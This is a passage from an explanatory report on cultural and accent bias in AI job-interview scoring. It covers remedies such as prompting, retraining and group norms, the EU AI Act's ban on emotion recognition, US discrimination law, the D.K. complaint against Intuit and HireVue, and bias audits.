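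*Unfair accent bias making hiring harsh on women*, a policy brief from the Australian National University, recommends an "accent-blind" process. An employer could use transcripts, or have a synthetic voice read every answer in the same accent. Either method would also remove the candidate's own delivery, so neither suits a job that depends on delivery.

### Instructing or retraining the model

An employer that tells an LLM to ignore a candidate's background may not reduce its bias. In *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions*, an instruction to disregard gender did not reduce the bias in any of the five models, which still inferred gender from the name.

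Kharchenko and co-authors tested three remedies for the penalty on hedged wording. They first told the models that hedging does not show a lack of confidence. Next, they kept that instruction but also asked the models to explain their reasoning before scoring, and gave them pairs of answers that deserved equal marks. Finally, they retrained the models. The table shows how far confident answers still outscored hedged ones on the five-point scale.

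| Model | No remedy | Instruction | Instruction, reasoning and examples | Retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command R+ | 0.605 | 0.630 | 0.550 | not tested |
| DeepSeek R1 1.5B | 0.390 | 0.220 | 0.290 | 0.029 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.645 | 0.585 | 0.725 | 0.245 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.550 | 0.540 | 0.635 | 0.045 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.300 | 1.115 | 0.955 | not tested |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 0.640 | 0.715 | 0.160 | 0.615 |
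| Phi-4 | 0.530 | 0.365 | 0.295 | 0.205 |
| Average | 0.666 | 0.596 | 0.516 | 0.228 |

The instruction alone reduced the average gap by only about a tenth, and it widened the gap for two models. Reasoning and examples helped OLMoE greatly but made Gemma and the smaller Llama worse than with no remedy. An employer therefore can't assume that a prompt that worked on one model will work on another.

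Retraining looks much more effective, but the article's figure of a 66% reduction compares the average gap in five models after retraining with the average in all seven before it. The researchers lacked the computing resources to retrain the two largest models, one of which had by far the widest gap. The five models they did retrain started with an average gap of 0.551, so the reduction was about 59%.

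The retraining was also flawed because its formula didn't reward a model for telling good answers from bad ones. It rewarded the model for treating hedged and confident versions of the same answer alike, in its scores and in its internal representations, and it penalised high scores. A model that gave everyone the lowest mark would come close to meeting these criteria. The results Kharchenko and co-authors report are score gaps, which can't show whether the retrained models were still useful for choosing between candidates.

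In one of their examples, they tell the model to give equal scores to a candidate who had learned about the company's recent expansion and another who believed they "saw something about" it. An employer could reasonably think that the surer candidate had done better research, so it is difficult to remove a penalty for style when the same words also show how much a candidate knows.

These were small open models, and the test was about hedging, which is not a reliable sign of any culture. Nobody appears to have tested whether instructions or retraining can narrow the score gap between candidates from different countries on the models employers were using in 2026.

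### Separate norms for each group

The most direct way to judge candidates by the norms of their own culture is to compare each one with the average for their group. In the opening example, the candidate from A is 0.2 above their group's average and the candidate from B is 0.4 above theirs, so the candidate from B ranks higher. Comparing candidates this way has the same effect as correcting the whole gap of 0.5. It assumes that the groups have equal ability, but the employer doesn't know whether they do.

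The averages also depend on who applies. If this year's applicants from B are mostly students and next year's have ten years' experience, the group's average will rise, so a candidate who gives the same answers next year will get a lower adjusted score.

The gap is also unlikely to be the same in every job. Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, studied 4 million applications to 156 employers, all assessed by one vendor's algorithms. Earlier studies, which pooled the vendor's data, had found little disadvantage for any group. The team examined each position separately and found that about 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people went to positions where the algorithms disadvantaged their group. A correction based on the overall average could be too small for some jobs and too large for others.

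In the United States, the Civil Rights Act of 1991 prohibits employers from adjusting scores on employment tests, setting different pass marks, or otherwise altering results on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. The Act does not list culture, but using separate norms for Nigerian candidates would be an adjustment based on national origin, and using them for Asian Americans would be one based on race.

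Booth and colleagues read the ban broadly. In their view, developers may not standardise voice measurements separately for men and women before feeding them to the model, or let facial-expression software adjust for skin colour to offset its lower accuracy on darker skin. They are psychologists and computer scientists, and a court might interpret the ban differently. But the act's central rule applies even when an employer knows that the scores are biased. An employer that had proved that measurement bias lowered one national group's scores by 0.3 still could not add 0.3 to them. It could, however, change the test for everybody by dropping a cue or rewriting a question.

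The ban can prevent fairer outcomes. Booth and colleagues cite a study of college admissions by Kleinberg and colleagues, which used real data to simulate an algorithm that used applicants' race. The algorithm could have helped colleges admit more Black students without lowering average grades. Booth and colleagues point out that using race to measure ability makes a test biased by definition, even when it leads to a fairer outcome.

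Where the law allows separate norms, the employer still has to decide who belongs to which group. The British group in *Invisible Filters* included four Irish and three American citizens, but it would have excluded someone born in Leicester whose first language was Gujarati instead of English. British norms based on that group would leave out many British people.

Migrants and people with mixed backgrounds don't clearly belong to one group. Suppose the correction for B is 0.3, and a candidate with one parent from each group scores 3.0 against 3.2 for a rival from A. She loses if the employer counts her as A and wins if it counts her as B. If it gives her half the correction, she has 3.15 and narrowly loses. Research offers little help with this choice. Asian American students mostly fell between European Americans and Hong Kong Chinese in how much excitement they conveyed, but that is also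 an average, and an employer could not use it to determine how a particular person had learned to present herself.

If the employer asks candidates to name their own culture, candidates have a reason to pick whichever one gets the larger score bonus. Software that guesses culture from a candidate's voice may often be wrong. The speech models that gave less helpful advice to speakers with some accents could identify an accent correctly barely more often than chance.

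A correction by nationality also treats everyone from a country as having its average style. An outspoken candidate from B would gain 0.3 points even though interviewers never misjudged them, while a reserved candidate from A would gain nothing, even though interviewers misread their reserve as they do with people from B.

Giving an LLM the candidate's nationality and asking it to apply that country's norms may introduce further stereotypes. *InsideOut* (2025) studied cultural bias in LLM-written interview scripts. Its word lists for Mexico, Papua New Guinea, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and Zambia all include "culture" and "traditional". A model asked to judge a Zambian accountant by Zambian norms might likewise rely on ideas about tradition that have little to do with how Zambian accountants talk. The researchers also included instructions against stereotypes in their prompts. Developers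 of scoring systems could try the same, but they would have to test how this affects scores.

Some jobs require a local style of communication. A salesperson, for example, may need to know how bluntly customers expect to hear bad news. The part of a score gap between cultural groups that reflects such a requirement is a real difference in ability to do the job, so adjusting scores to remove it would lead the employer to choose less suitable candidates.

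But the employer needs evidence that the job really requires the style. Whether callers got their problems solved is good evidence. Their satisfaction ratings are weaker evidence, because a caller may mark down an accent that he understood well. How quickly people can learn the style also matters. If a new employee can pick it up in two weeks, a low interview score for it is a poor reason to reject her.

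### Letting recruiters question the score

The remaining remedy is to leave the score unchanged and let a recruiter overrule it. Rao and co-authors cite research in which explanations made people less likely to rely too heavily on AI. They also warn that trust in AI may vary with culture. A manager in India might accept a score that a British manager would check, and so apply Western norms to Indian candidates without noticing.

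Recruiters may also defer to the software even when it gives no explanation. University of Washington's *People mirror AI systems hiring biases, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which 528 people chose candidates for 16 jobs, from computer systems analyst to housekeeper. They saw résumés from equally qualified white, Black, Hispanic and Asian men, sometimes with recommendations from a simulated AI. The university reports that people showed little bias without the recommendations but followed the AI's bias when they had them. Recruiters may therefore be better at checking a score if they form an opinion before seeing it.

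An employer can also make the score matter less by lowering the pass mark for everyone, without knowing anyone's culture. Teodorescu and colleagues found that lower pass marks reduced the differences between men and women on two measures of fairness. The effect can be large. With a gap of half a standard deviation, lowering the pass mark far enough changes the pass rates in the earlier example from 20% and 9% to 80% and 63%. But if the groups are the same size, about five times as many people then reach the next stage, which removes much of the reason for buying the software.

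## What the law allows employers to score

European Union law bans employers from scoring some things, chiefly emotions inferred from a candidate's face or voice. American law rarely bans the scoring of a particular cue and mainly restricts scoring that puts people at a disadvantage because of race, sex, national origin, disability or similar traits. Some states also require employers to tell candidates about the scoring and get their consent.

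### The European ban on inferring emotions

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU's AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban has applied since February 2025. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

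The article does not mention job candidates. The Commission's interpretation, in *EU Commission Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices Established by the AI Act*, extends "workplace" to candidates during selection and hiring, because the imbalance of power between employer and worker already exists at that stage. The guidelines' examples of illegal uses include emotion recognition in recruitment.

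The Commission also limits the ban to emotions inferred from biometric data. The article contains no such limit, but the Commission takes it from the Act's definition of emotion recognition systems for consistency. Under the Act, biometric data means personal data that software extracts from someone's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, such as facial expressions, gestures and the voice. EU data protection law uses the term only for data that can identify a person, but the AI Act has no such requirement. A measurement of someone's pitch can therefore be biometric data even if thousands of people have the same pitch.

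On this reading, the ban does not apply to software that infers emotion from written text. The Commission's example is software that infers emotion from an article's content to describe its tone. The ban still applies to software that infers emotion from the way a person types.

The European Commission's *Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices* (2025) states that the guidelines are not binding. The EU's Court of Justice has the final word and could decide that the article covers emotions inferred from any source. An employer that scores enthusiasm in transcripts is relying on an exemption that the article doesn't contain.

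### Four features under the ban

Whether a smile score is legal depends on how the employer uses it. The guidelines count concluding that a person is happy as emotion recognition, but not observing that the person is smiling, so a broadcaster may count how often its newsreaders smile at the camera. The ban therefore doesn't cover software that only counts a candidate's smiles, but it probably covers software that turns the count into a score for enthusiasm.

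The ban is harder to apply to a regression that gives smiles a positive weight in an overall score but never names an emotion. The vendor could argue that the regression predicts job performance and infers nothing about feelings. That argument would be weaker if the vendor had chosen to score smiles because smiling people seem friendly. The Commission also warns against evading the ban by calling an emotion an attitude.

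A "confidence" score based on pitch is probably illegal. Pitch comes from the voice, so the score's legality depends on whether confidence is an emotion. Confidence is not among the Act's examples, which include excitement, embarrassment and shame, but the list is not exhaustive and the Commission wants a broad reading. The Commission treats software that detects anxiousness in students during an online exam as illegal, and sounding confident is close to not sounding anxious. A vendor's best defence would be that the score describes how the speech affects listeners, not how the speaker feels.

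Software can count how many words a candidate speaks per minute without inferring an emotion, so the ban doesn't apply to counting. It would apply if the software used the count to infer that the candidate was nervous.

Inferring enthusiasm from a transcript is probably legal. Enthusiasm is an emotion in the broad sense, but the evidence for it here is text. The Commission's example concerns a written article, so somebody could argue that a transcript is different because software produced it from a voice. The example about typing suggests otherwise, because if the way a person types is biometric data and the content is not, the same distinction applies to how a candidate speaks and what she says.

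Models that take in sound directly are hard to classify. An employer that asks one to rate enthusiasm is inferring emotion from a voice. Even if the employer asks it to rate only clarity, the model may give an excited speaker a higher score. A footnote in the guidelines suggests that, when a company puts a system on the market, the ban covers technology that is merely capable of inferring emotions. Read literally, the footnote could extend the ban to many general audio models that vendors sell for hiring.

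### High-risk duties from December 2027

Hiring systems outside the ban are still "high-risk" under the Act, whichever cues they use, but the duties attached to that label do not yet apply. The EU postponed them in Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, which took effect on 27 July 2026, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new date for employment systems.

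Employers will then have to assign oversight to people with the training and authority to question a score. Article 10 of the Act will also require vendors to check their data for bias and to consider the geographical and behavioural setting where the system will be used. This is the closest the Act comes to a rule about culture. A vendor that trained its model on American interviews would have to consider whether that data suits candidates in Portugal.

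### Discrimination law in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 prohibits employers from discriminating by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. It covers both intentional discrimination and disparate impact, which occurs when an apparently neutral practice excludes far more people from one group. An employer can defend such a practice by showing that it is job-related and necessary for the business. Since the law forbids adjusting scores by group, an employer that can't justify the practice has to change it for everyone.

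Title VII doesn't mention accents, but courts treat them as closely tied to national origin. In *Fragante v. City and County of Honolulu* (1989), a federal appeals court held that an employer may reject a person for an accent only if it materially interferes with the job. The court still ruled against the applicant, a Filipino man who had come first in the written test for a clerk's job, because the work was largely answering questions from the public. Under that standard, a hotel might be allowed to score receptionists, but not accountants, on how easily guests could understand them.

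The Americans with Disabilities Act (ADA) requires employers to choose and run tests so that the results reflect an applicant's skills and not an impairment, unless the test is meant to measure the impaired skill. Employers must also provide reasonable accommodations, such as captions for a deaf applicant.

Neither law treats words as safer to score than voices. A model that marks down phrasing common among people from one country can cause disparate impact, just as it can by marking down their accent.

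The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces both laws, has become less active in this area. It removed its guidance on AI and discrimination after President Trump took office, as the trade publication HR Dive reported. Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) describes a presidential order directing the agency to drop disparate-impact claims from its enforcement. Applicants can still bring such claims themselves.

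Applicants may also be able to sue the software company. In *Mobley v. Workday*, a case about tools that rank job applicants, a federal court let claims go ahead on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. Epstein Becker Green's *Workplace AI Regulation in 2026* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the judge also held that California's discrimination law may protect applicants for jobs in other states, because Workday allegedly develops and runs the tools from California.

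What a score is meant to measure can create a separate legal problem. The law firm Proskauer describes an earlier dispute over a video interview at the pharmacy chain CVS. The interview allegedly scored "reliability, honesty, and integrity", and the applicant sued under a Massachusetts law that restricts lie detectors.

### Illinois and California

Illinois has regulated AI analysis of recorded interviews since January 2020. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Disclosure of the use of artificial intelligence analysis*, an employer must tell candidates beforehand that AI may analyse the video, explain how the AI works and what general types of characteristics it uses, and get their consent. Text-only scoring probably doesn't avoid these duties, because software has to process the recording to produce a transcript. If a candidate asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days, according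 to Fisher Phillips' *New Privacy Protections Introduced in Illinois*.

Since January 2026, Illinois employers have also had to tell applicants when they use AI in any hiring decision. Epstein Becker Green reports that the state proposed detailed rules for these notices in May and withdrew them in June, so employers don't know exactly what a notice must contain.

Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 does distinguish between face, voice and words. A company needs written consent before it collects a "voiceprint" or a scan of someone's facial geometry, and the state's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that people can sue without showing harm beyond the violation itself. Software that maps a face to track its muscles may well fall under this law. Average loudness is less likely to count as a voiceprint, which usually means a pattern that can identify a speaker. The words of an answer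 are not biometric data under the law.

California changed its employment regulations on 1 October 2025. The California Civil Rights Council's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025) presents the new rules as clarifying how existing discrimination law applies to automated systems. The rules cover both systems that make decisions alone and systems that help a person make them.

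Foley & Lardner's *California Leads the Way with New Regulations Addressing Use of AI* quotes an example from the state's rules, in which software that analyses "tone of voice, facial expressions or other physical characteristics or behavior" may discriminate on grounds that include national origin and disability. California therefore does not ban scoring a smile or a tone of voice, but an employer that does so would struggle to claim that it could not have foreseen the risk.

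In October 2026 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) asked California to investigate Criteria Corporation under state law. In the company's Emotify test, candidates match facial expressions to emotions, and the ACLU argues that this closely resembles diagnostic tests for autism (ACLU, 2026). The ACLU is also concerned that Criteria's AI video interviews work less well for people with accents.

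### The complaint against Intuit and HireVue

On 19 March 2025 the ACLU and other lawyers filed a complaint against HireVue and the financial software company Intuit with the EEOC and the Colorado Civil Rights Division. It focuses on transcripts and captions in recorded interviews rather than facial analysis. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) identifies the applicant only as D.K. She is a Pawnee woman who is Deaf, communicates in American Sign Language, and speaks English with a deaf accent.

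D.K. had worked for Intuit during tax seasons since 2019 and received a bonus every year. As a tax expert lead, she supported a team of about 400 people. In 2024 a manager encouraged her to apply for the next position up, seasonal manager, and Intuit asked her to record an interview on HireVue's platform. The interview had about a dozen video questions, mostly on how she would handle situations such as an employee arriving late.

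D.K. says she had warned Intuit the year before that the platform might exclude disabled applicants. This time she asked for captions typed by a person. According to the complaint, Intuit replied that she could turn on subtitles in the software, but no such option appeared. She had to use her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes on complicated words.

Intuit rejected her in August 2024. A feedback email in September told her to give more concise and direct answers, project confidence and "practice active listening".

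The complaint says that Intuit broke the law by refusing the captions she needed to follow the questions. It also says that HireVue's speech recogniser probably mistranscribed her answers, and that a language model then scored the faulty transcript. It cites a study in which recognisers got about half the words wrong for deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers. Its race claim is based partly on the argument that recognisers also make more mistakes with Indigenous speakers of English.

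Speech recognition had already caused problems for D.K. at Intuit. The company used software to check whether employees followed a script with customers, and the software gave her a low score. She learned that it had misheard her and wrongly reported that she was leaving the script. Intuit moved her from telephone calls to text chat, although customers had rated her calls well.

Both companies told HR Dive that the complaint was entirely without merit. Intuit said it provides reasonable accommodations to all candidates. HireVue's chief executive, Jeremy Friedman, said Intuit "did not use a HireVue AI-based assessment".

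If Friedman is right, the argument about HireVue's scoring fails, but the one about captions does not. D.K. bases her belief that HireVue's software produced the feedback on the email's return address and generic wording, which are weak evidence of how Intuit scored her interview. People at Intuit may have watched the recording, in which case they, rather than a speech recogniser, may have misjudged her way of speaking. Intuit's records should show how it scored the interview, but according to the complaint, the company had given her only a minimal part of her personnel file.

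If software did score a transcript, the small average effects that Hickman, Langer and colleagues found would not help HireVue much, because a transcript with half the words wrong may contain little of the answer.

D.K.'s case appears to have led to no public ruling, settlement or lawsuit by December 2026. *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, a page by Public Justice, one of the groups representing her, lists no outcome. Her federal race claim rests on disparate impact, which the EEOC now has orders not to pursue. She could still take that claim to court herself, and her claims about captions and Colorado law depend less on the EEOC.

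### Whether the rules favour text-only scoring

The European ban gives employers a strong reason not to judge emotion from voices and faces, and the Illinois biometric law makes face scanning riskier. Neither law requires employers to score only candidates' words. A European employer may still use audio to score pronunciation or pace, subject to discrimination law. HireVue gave up facial analysis years before the EU ban, so legal pressure can't be the only reason for the industry's move towards text.

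The ban may instead lead vendors to measure enthusiasm from transcripts. One reason the AI Act gives for the ban is that "expression of emotions vary considerably across cultures and situations". Wording also varies across cultures, as the applications from European American and Hong Kong students showed. Yet under the Commission's guidelines, the ban covers models that infer enthusiasm from smiles but not those that infer it from words.

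American law gives text-only scoring less protection. D.K.'s complaint challenges the transcript that such scoring relies on, and an employer may have to let candidates like her answer in writing or have a person listen to their answers.

### What required audits count

New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent bias audit of automated hiring tools, and employers must publish a summary. For a tool that produces scores, the auditor first finds the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates. The result for each group is then

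impact ratio = group's share above the median / highest share in any group

The auditor calculates this ratio by sex, by race or ethnicity, and for combinations of the two, such as Black women. The law sets no minimum, but American employers often treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act* (2023) has a narrower requirement. Employers that rely solely on AI analysis of a video to decide who gets an in-person interview must report the race and ethnicity of the people they accept and reject. Neither law requires data on nationality, first language or country of schooling.

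Suppose that 400 White and 100 Asian candidates take an interview that software scores from transcripts. Of the Asian candidates, 80 grew up in the United States and 44 of them score above the median. The other 20 have recently arrived from India, and only 4 of them do. Since half of the 500 candidates are above the median, 202 of the White candidates must be. The ratio for Asian candidates is

(48/100) / (202/400) ≈ 0.95

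which looks harmless. For the recent arrivals alone it would be 0.20/0.505, or about 0.40. The same audit would count a Polish applicant as White, and the web designer with the Nigerian accent together with Black Americans who have lived in the country all their lives.

This kind of audit can detect cultural bias if the people affected make up most of a racial category, but it can't show whether the bias came from wording, transcription errors or something else. It also doesn't compare people of equal ability, so the ratio can't prove or rule out measurement bias.

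Employers have some reason to test more than the law requires. In California, courts and agencies may consider whether an employer tested for bias, and Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) advises that an audit can help. National origin is a protected trait there, so an employer that had tested only for race and sex would have a weaker defence against a claim of national origin discrimination.

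Other developments weaken the pressure to test hiring tools for bias. Colorado passed a law requiring annual impact assessments but repealed it before it took effect. The replacement, due in January 2027, focuses on notices. In the Workday case, a judge ruled in May 2026 that bias tests prepared at a lawyer's direction can remain confidential, though facts about how a tool performed cannot.

In Europe, the 2026 amendment extended the legal basis for processing personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This should make it easier for vendors to compare scores by ethnic origin. An American employer could start by adding questions about first language and country of schooling to its voluntary survey on race and sex, and keeping the answers from anyone who makes hiring decisions.
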